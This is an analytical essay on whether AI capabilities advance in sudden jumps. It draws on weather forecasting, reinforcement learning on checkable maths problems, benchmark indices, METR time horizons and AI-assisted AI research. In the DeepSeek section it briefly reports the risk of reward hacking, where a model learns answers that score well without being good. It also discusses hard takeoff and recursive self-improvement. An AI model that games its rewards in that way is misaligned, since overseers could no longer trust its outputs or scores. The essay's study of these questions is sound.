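Learned weather models depend on physics-based models for both their training data and the starting conditions of each forecast. ERA5 comes from a physics-based model, and so does the analysis that starts each AIFS forecast. Daryl Kleist, a deputy director at NOAA, told reporters that much of the gain in skill came from training on such analyses. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in 2026, the existing AIFS ensemble did worse when it started from the upgraded model's analyses, so ECMWF had to release a retrained version on the same day as the upgrade.

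Researchers are trying to remove this dependence. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that predicts the weather directly from observations, without an analysis. A version of AIFS trained on observations reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. The reconstruction was coarse and underestimated the strength of hurricanes, and ECMWF still regards ERA5 as the trusted source of training data.

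Until such systems match the established ones, learned forecasting adds to decades of physics-based work. The first learned models were cheap partly because ECMWF had already paid for the data. AlphaFold benefited from the Protein Data Bank in the same way.

### A jump in a field that was not small

Weather forecasting was a large, well-funded field with a precise objective, although squared error is an imperfect one. Developers can check a model easily by testing it on years of weather that it never saw in training. The field also had public benchmarks. National centres have long exchanged scores under common rules, and WeatherBench gave machine-learning researchers a shared dataset and set of scores in 2020. Lam and colleagues credit such benchmarks with helping learned forecasts to improve.

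Weather forecasting could still fit the view that jumps need a small field if learned forecasting counts as its own field. That field was small until 2022, judging by Keisler's budget. But almost any large field contains a few people trying an unusual method, so if each such group counts as a separate field, heavy investment could never rule out a jump. The people who ran the large physics-based programmes would still have faced a jump.

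The size of the jump fits the idea that prior investment makes jumps smaller. Learned models were about three years ahead in the upper air, compared with about ten for AlphaGo Zero, and ECMWF had its own learned model in service less than two and a half years after Pangu-Weather appeared. Part of the difference may come from the atmosphere, because small errors in the starting conditions grow until no method can recover the details. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for accurate forecasts of severe weather at one to two weeks. With that caution, weather forecasting is evidence against the claim that well-funded fields do not jump, and it supports the weaker claim that their jumps are smaller.

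## Mathematics: general models trained on answers that can be checked

The fastest recent gains in mathematics came from large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Learned weather models came from small teams at the edge of a large field, but language models are at the centre of a much larger one. They are the main product of companies such as OpenAI, and mathematics is only one of their uses. In a November 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that giant jumps would surprise him wherever many people were already making steady progress, and that valuable domains usually attract many people. Mathematics is a useful test of his view because the field is crowded but the answers are often easy to check.

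### How a model learns from marked attempts

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A company starts with a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, then sets it problems that a program can mark. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave a detailed account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model called R1-Zero in a repeated cycle:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at a question. They differ because the software picks each word partly at random. Every attempt contains some reasoning and then a final answer.
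2. A program marks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. The program also gives a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate, labelled parts.
3. The training software compares each attempt with the others at the same question.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and worse ones less likely. The cycle then starts again with new questions.

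The comparison in the third step uses a simple formula:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 attempts, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt were right, it would score 3.87, so rare successes have the most influence. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from their answers. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve some of the time.

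DeepSeek also limited how much the model could change in one step. Once an update has made a good attempt more likely by a set amount, making it even more likely adds nothing to the training objective. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier version.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The attempts grew longer, and the model increasingly went back to check earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of how to reason. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both the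 score and the length rose sharply, which shows that raising a limit can produce a sudden gain even within a single training run.

### Checking a proof instead of an answer

Checking a final answer does not show whether the reasoning was sound, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a final number. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can be used to check the reasoning itself. A mathematician writes a statement and its proof as code, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so it judges proofs as reliably as the rules of Go determine a winner.

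Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on AlphaZero that practised on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. Before attempting one of the hardest problems, it generates many variations of it and trains on those. This makes AlphaProof a specialist that needs a lot of computing for each hard problem, whereas R1-Zero started from a general model and learned from ordinary text.

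### Wei's claim about verification

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the success of such methods into a general rule in 2025. He claimed that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in direct proportion. By his account, a task suits training if it meets five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
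- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, and not only passed or failed.

Agreement about quality and an accurate check make the objective precise, while speed and scale make it possible to check many answers quickly. Wei doesn't mention the size of the field, and neither did Hassabis in his three criteria. Karpathy made a similar claim when he called verifiability the feature that best predicts what a neural network can learn to do.

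Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by working on it beforehand. Checking someone else's code by reading it is slow, but once somebody has written good test cases, a computer can check any number of programs against them. So part of the investment in a checkable field goes into building the checks.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he acknowledges that hard-to-verify benchmarks seldom become popular, so the successes people see are mostly on tasks that fit his rule. The word "proportion" is also too precise, since nobody has a unit for ease of training. The rule seems more useful for predicting which tasks AI will eventually do than when it will do them. Go was as easy to verify in 1968 as in 2015. Mathematics had answer keys long before language models existed, and the change came when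 the models became good enough to produce some right answers to learn from.

### Olympiad medals in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students. Contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve six problems in total, each worth seven points. Nearly all the marks are for proofs. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, had solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal, but took much longer than students are allowed. Nature Asia (2025) notes that AlphaProof still had limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

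A year later, general language models did better within the time limit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems for 35 points, the threshold for gold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the announcements and reactions in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Neither model had tools or internet access, and both wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions and required them to agree.

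The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with each other or with students' scores. He pointed out that a team of students would do much better if its leader could give hints, choose the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw when none was good enough. His warning applies less to Google's result, which the Olympiad had agreed to grade officially, but Google had still given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems.

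*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, also attributes the medals partly to an unusual set of problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest in May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals showed better reliability rather than a new ability. Each model had one chance to submit, and its five proofs contained no gaps.

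### The odds Christiano and Yudkowsky gave

Christiano and Yudkowsky had estimated the probability of this result more than three years earlier. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at an Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, under the contest's time limits. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky's forecast for gold was at least 16%, and Christiano used 16% to score it.

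They had agreed to keep score in bits, where one bit is a factor of two between their probabilities. Yudkowsky had put the probability of a gold medal at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so the gold medal scored Yudkowsky log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit. Without one, Christiano would have scored log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted both equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. But Christiano thought a much smaller update would also be reasonable, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

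Other people hadn't expected a gold medal in 2025 either. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he had thought it very unlikely when he joined the company. On the prediction site Manifold, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% shortly before the contest. It later resolved to yes, and a reader of Christiano's original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

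Yudkowsky could claim the bit, and some support for his view that AI progress is hard to predict. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would make him think powerful AI was closer, and would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very abruptly, from 30% to about 50%. But Christiano could point out that no system had solved the hardest problem of 2025, as he had expected. His low odds on gold rested partly on the difficulty of unusual combinatorics problems, which ask about arrangements and counting, and the unsolved problem was one of these. His forecast for mathematics as a whole was further off. In a comment on the market before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

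Christiano had also written that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. That was a fair description in 2022, but the systems that settled the bet came out of a far larger effort to build general models, and OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said his team had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. The result is therefore better evidence about crowded fields than Christiano expected, but only if someone can show that it was a jump.

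### Why years ahead cannot be computed

Nobody can calculate how many years ahead of trend the Olympiad results were, because the formula needs an earlier rate of progress, and Christiano noted in 2022 that there was practically no trend to extrapolate. The two medal results show a gain of seven points in a year, but the problems, time limits and kinds of system all changed between them.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems by mathematicians, is harder and more precise, and a program can check every answer. The best score on Tier 4, its most difficult group of problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to the technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It reached 48% in May 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared that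 the tier could no longer distinguish between the best models.

A new benchmark has no past trend against which to judge a rise from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, however large it looks. Its makers choose problems that current systems cannot solve, so the first score is low by design. Testing older models would not help much, because nearly all of them would score close to zero. The trend would then be flat, and the formula breaks down on a flat trend, as it did for protein folding.

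The only available trend comes from the benchmark's first ten months, when the best score rose by 43 points, or 4.3 a month. At that pace, the next 49.6 points would have taken about eleven and a half months, but they took four. That would put GPT-6 Astra between seven and eight months ahead of trend. This is a weak estimate, because it treats two scores as a trend and the test changed in between. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems to replace the original 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If an answer key is wrong, the program marks correct solutions as failures, so the correction may account for some of the rise.

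Forecasts offer another baseline, although they measure surprise rather than progress. A series that Mowshowitz quotes gives the median predicted date for an AI gold medal at the Olympiad:

| Forecast made in | Predicted year | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 18 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 4 |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 3 |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 1 |

Between 2021 and 2022, long before any system won a medal, forecasters moved their predicted date up by 14 years. The 2021 forecast alone makes the result look like a jump of 18 years, but the last yearly forecast was off by one year. Alexander Wei also underestimated progress in 2021, when he predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

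FrontierMath supports Jason Wei's rule, since its problems meet at least his first four conditions and AI solved them about as quickly as he expected. After the 2025 Olympiad, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said it was unclear whether skill at school-level problems would extend to modern research mathematics. The FrontierMath results partly resolve this doubt, since the skill evidently did extend to problems whose answers a program can check.

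### From checkable problems to other tasks

A broad jump would require gains to spread to tasks that a program can't mark. DeepSeek's two models give some direct evidence on whether they do. R1-Zero, which trained only on problems that a program could mark, did well in mathematics, programming contests and science questions but poorly in writing and open-ended questions. It also mixed English and Chinese in a single answer.

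DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in several stages. It started with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and it rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek then trained the model on selected examples, many of them unrelated to mathematics or code. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) puts their number at about 800,000 and describes this stage as restoring the model's general abilities.

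The comparison doesn't clearly show a failure to transfer, because R1-Zero's poor writing may come from a missing stage of training. Companies usually train a model on examples of good answers before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero. A better experiment would give two copies of a finished model the same training, add checkable problems for only one of them, and ask judges to compare their essays without knowing which copy wrote which.

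For tasks without a right answer, DeepSeek replaced the marking program with a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It trained this network on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from an earlier DeepSeek model. Such a reward is easy to compute but not very accurate. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that longer training against it can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, but it used the marking programs for mathematics and code through all 10,400 steps of R1-Zero's training. This suggests that the quality of the check limits how far this kind of training can go.

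Written proofs are harder to check than AIME answers but easier to check than essays. No program can reliably check them, but mathematicians agree closely on what makes one valid. By early 2025, models trained on final answers could solve many AIME problems, yet in March none of them did well at first on the American national contest, which asks for proofs. By July, two companies had models that each wrote five complete proofs at the Olympiad. Models that were good at finding answers were not automatically good at writing proofs, but much of that gap closed in only about four months.

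The companies' methods affect how far the result generalises. Google trained its model on theorem-proving data, among other things. OpenAI said that its model used general methods, and Alexander Wei wrote that proofs had required going beyond rewards that a program can clearly verify. If so, checkability would matter less in future than Jason Wei's rule implies. But OpenAI gave no details, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody outside the company had seen direct evidence of the model's wider abilities.

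There are also signs that models can do part of the checking themselves. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, asked publicly released models to write 32 solutions to each Olympiad problem and choose one by judging them in a knockout tournament. The best model fully solved one of the harder problems and came close on two others. According to Epoch AI, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed to have reached gold-medal level with a released Google model, without further training, by using a program to organise its attempts. Nobody had independently confirmed the claim. If models can judge proofs this well, their judgements could serve as rewards for training models to write proofs. Judging essays or business plans this way would be harder, because experts disagree about what makes them good.

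OpenAI's proofs show that training can neglect clear writing when nobody rewards it. The proofs were correct, but Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, compared their style to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker, full of muttered reassurances. The Olympiad's graders found most of Google's proofs easy to follow. Google had given its model high-quality solutions, so the clearer writing may have come from human examples rather than from any check.

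## General language models: broad ability measured by combined scores

A model can improve at mathematics and little else, so a broad jump would show up only in measures that cover many kinds of task. General language models have a precise objective that is easy to check, although the common reply to the Go and protein folding examples assumes that general ability has none of the four properties. However, scoring well on that objective is not the same as having the abilities people want from these models.

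### Next-word prediction and the scaling laws

In the first stage of training, a language model reads existing text and predicts each next word. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training software scores every prediction by a simple formula:

error = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If p was 0.5, the error is 0.69, and if p was 0.01, it is 4.6. The text already contains the correct word, so checking a prediction takes almost no work, and a company can run trillions of checks.

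In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the average error falls along a smooth curve as models, training texts and computing budgets grow. Ten times as much computing lowered the error by about 11%, and the pattern held over many factors of ten. DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann published a revised formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

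error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and 1.69 is the error that would remain for a model of unlimited size, because text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times as much computing and lowers the error to 1.81. Later researchers disputed the constants, but the curve is smooth with any of their values. The error could therefore drop suddenly only if a company suddenly spent far more than its rivals.

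An error of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 14%, and an error of 1.81 means about 16%. We can't tell from those percentages whether the larger model can find a fault in a contract. The average counts every word equally, so getting the one decisive number wrong in a 200-word solution barely raises the model's error.

Since 2024, companies have also supplemented this stage with long periods of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which produced "reasoning models" that write out their working before they answer. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reported in October 2025 that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% that year. Gains like these came largely without bigger training runs, so the scaling laws for next-word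 error could not have predicted them. They were also strongest where answers are easy to verify. Epoch AI found that several measures of ability rose faster after reasoning models appeared, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

General ability has no fixed public benchmark. Models soon score close to the maximum on any one test, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. Epoch AI's answer is to combine many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a first version with nearly 40 tests. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index score to its expected result:

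expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

C is the model's index score, d is the difficulty of the test, and a is the steepness of the test's curve. This is the Elo formula with a test in place of the opponent. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models took different tests, just as two chess players' ratings can be compared even if the players have never met. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

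Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven more tests would be added to the public index, and old scores change slightly between editions. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has 125.8 points in one edition and 126.2 in another. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has 166 points according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, though Epoch AI has also published 167.

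Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025 to see whether progress had changed speed. In the best fit, scores rise by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The 90% ranges are wide, at 6 to 11 points a year before the change and 13 to 18 after it, and the change could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI compared the two lines with a single straight line but not with a curve that steepens gradually, so progress may have sped up without a sharp break.

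### The fastest half-year

The index rose fastest in the second half of 2024. The best score went from 130.0 in June, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, to 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, that 12.7-point gain would have taken a year and a half. The index was therefore about one year ahead of trend, though this estimate depends on the earlier rate.

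| Earlier rate | Points a year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3.7 |
| Trend before April 2024, low end | 6 | 1.6 |
| Trend before April 2024, best estimate | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Trend before April 2024, high end | 11 | 0.7 |
| Trend after April 2024 | 15.5 | 0.3 |

The 3.7 years in the first row overstates the half-year's gain because the trend starts at GPT-4, an unusually strong model. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI, so a line that begins there is nearly flat, partly because rivals were still catching up. The last row understates the gain because its trend includes the half-year itself. One year is the most defensible figure.

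AI Impacts keeps the old rate as the baseline after a single burst, and by that rule the lead over the old trend kept growing after o1. The index rose 36 points in the 2.2 years between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. At the old rate of 8.3 points a year, that rise would have taken 4.3 years, so GPT-6 Astra was about two years ahead of the old trend. About half of that lead came in the first six months and the rest over the next 21 months. People had time to notice the faster pace, which Epoch AI estimates at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

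Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all calculations of this kind. He argues that a degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether a gain from 130 to 131 on an index of AI ability is as large as a gain from 160 to 161. If points were easier to gain around 140 than around 125, the half-year in 2024 would be less remarkable than it looks. The size of the jump in protein folding also depended on the scale.

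Lewis accepts that scores can usually rank models correctly, and the rankings are enough to show how long each leader stayed in front. GPT-4 led for about a year, and o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. These figures show that no company has moved far ahead of the others since GPT-4, but because they measure leads over rivals, they would not reveal a jump that every company made together.

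Many developers are working on general ability. The index covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and dozens of others. If one of them finds a better method, several others can usually match it within months, as AlphaFold 2's rivals nearly did with far less money.

### Readings from late 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points more than GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. That is about 15 points a year, and it puts the index less than a month ahead of its trend since 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

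Anthropic's figures are more striking. METR, a Berkeley research organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result: since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the company's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). A year at that pace puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend (range 0.5 to 1.8).

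METR's data included three unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader could argue from the public models alone for a single step at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was also catching up with the leaders. Epoch AI's scores suggest that catching up explains only about a fifth of Anthropic's gain. Its best public model in September 2025 was three points behind GPT-5, and nine months later Claude Fable 5 took the lead, scoring 15.6 points higher than that earlier Anthropic model.

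A high index score does not guarantee that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two had the highest index scores. A single score also hides uneven ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

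### Task length as a measure of ability

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is in units of human time rather than index points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks. The model's success rate falls as the human time increases, so METR fits a curve to this decline and finds the time at which it crosses 50%. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, o1 about 40 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about 12 hours.

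METR first found that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it recalculated this with a new set of tasks. On the new set, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old one, and since 2024 it is 89 days (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Some of this faster growth came from the choice of tasks, because the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper.

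The older tasks can be used to check the index. On those tasks, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes 11 months later. That is 2.9 doublings, which would have taken 20 months at the old pace, so Opus 4.5 was about nine months ahead of trend. But METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 109 to 1,225 minutes, which would put it anywhere from about a month behind trend to about two years ahead.

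Time horizons are also an uneven unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 fell within the range where gains were easier. Growth since then has been in a harder range, so progress may have accelerated more than the doubling times suggest.

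The index and the time horizon roughly agree. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon (at 80% success instead of 50%). At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same pace for METR's original chart. But both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score, so both could be wrong about work that is harder to score.

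By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 5 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not set an upper limit on its ability. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, so a real jump at that level would have been hard to distinguish from noise.

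METR released a harder set in November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had already criticised the original chart because every task behind it had to be automatically scorable. The new results suggest that his concern was justified and that automatically scorable tasks cover only part of general ability.

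### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on single tests can rise much more sharply than these broad measures. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in a game-like environment it has never seen, without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People solve essentially all of the environments. The best model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Within six months, the best score was 62.7% on the same type of harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

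| Model | Released | ARC-AGI-3 | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.5% | 155 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30% | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 166 |

The same three models span 11 points on the index. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that gain would take a little over nine months, but it took seven. The index was therefore two or three months ahead of trend, while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost nothing to nearly two thirds.

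Under Epoch AI's formula, a small gain in general ability produces a large gain in score on a test with a steep curve. If a test has a difficulty of 164 and a steepness of 0.5, models with 155, 162 and 166 points would be expected to score about 1%, 27% and 73%, which is not far from their real results on ARC-AGI-3. I chose the difficulty and steepness to fit those results, so the match does not prove that ARC-AGI-3 follows such a curve, but it does show that scores on the test can rise this steeply without a jump in general ability.

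ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that this harness lets the model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard one removes it after every move. The difference between 0.5% and 99.9% therefore reflects both a better model and a better setup.

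Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the model "a meaningful step change". The foundation also cautioned that its environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. Earlier tests justify that caution. By 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

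### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sharp rises on single tests since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

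Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness often comes from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model needs all ten, and each step succeeds independently with probability s. The chance of finishing the task is s multiplied by itself ten times:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
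|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

When the success rate per step on a ten-step task rises from 80% to 95%, success on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. With credit for each correct step, the average score rises from 8 out of 10 to 9.5. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the improvement was smooth.

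Wei and his colleagues had considered this explanation and noted that it does not cover every case. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with most of its digits right, so for that person the jump is real and the smooth curve is useful only as a warning. It can give that warning if researchers know which steps a task involves and can score them separately, as engineers could track the range of aeroplanes before anyone flew the Atlantic. Few people know the steps in advance for a task such as running a small business.

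The same arithmetic helps explain the exponential growth in METR's time horizon. A model that succeeds on 80% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about three steps. At 95%, it has an even chance at about 13 steps, and at 99%, about 69. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can finish, so steady improvements in reliability make the horizon grow faster and faster.

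Schaeffer's argument concerns models that grow in size while the training method stays much the same. The index rose fastest in the half-year when OpenAI added a new method, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, to produce o1. A smooth curve of accuracy on each step would not have predicted that change, because it described models trained the old way.

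## AI research: the task on which a broad jump would depend

Human researchers worked out the training method behind o1. If AI systems could find and test such methods themselves, each generation of models could help build a better one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. A jump in AI research ability could therefore raise many other abilities. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano conceded that "if AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero, then it would happen extremely fast". AlphaZero learned chess in hours because each game gave it an exact result and it could easily practice against itself. Christiano doubted that AI research would go the same way, because he expected few big jumps in fields where many people already work.

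He also expected AI to get continuously better at advancing AI research without human help, and he thought researchers could measure this. Yudkowsky expected little effect until AI systems were nearly complete. Having 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium, he said, does not give you even 10% of the impact. Companies have since begun to publish measurements, mostly of their own models.

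### Which parts of the work a computer can score

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Three of the four properties vary a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Precise objective | Cheap checking | Public benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | yes | yes | yes |
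| Improving a small model's test score | yes | yes | yes |
| Testing a method at full scale | partly | no | no |
| Judging whether a result is sound | no | no | no |
| Choosing the question | no | no | no |

The fourth property, a small field with modest prior investment, doesn't hold for AI research as a whole. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. But a large field can still contain neglected work. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of 1,000. Nobody had thought the work worth the time, which the engineer in charge estimated at four years for one person.

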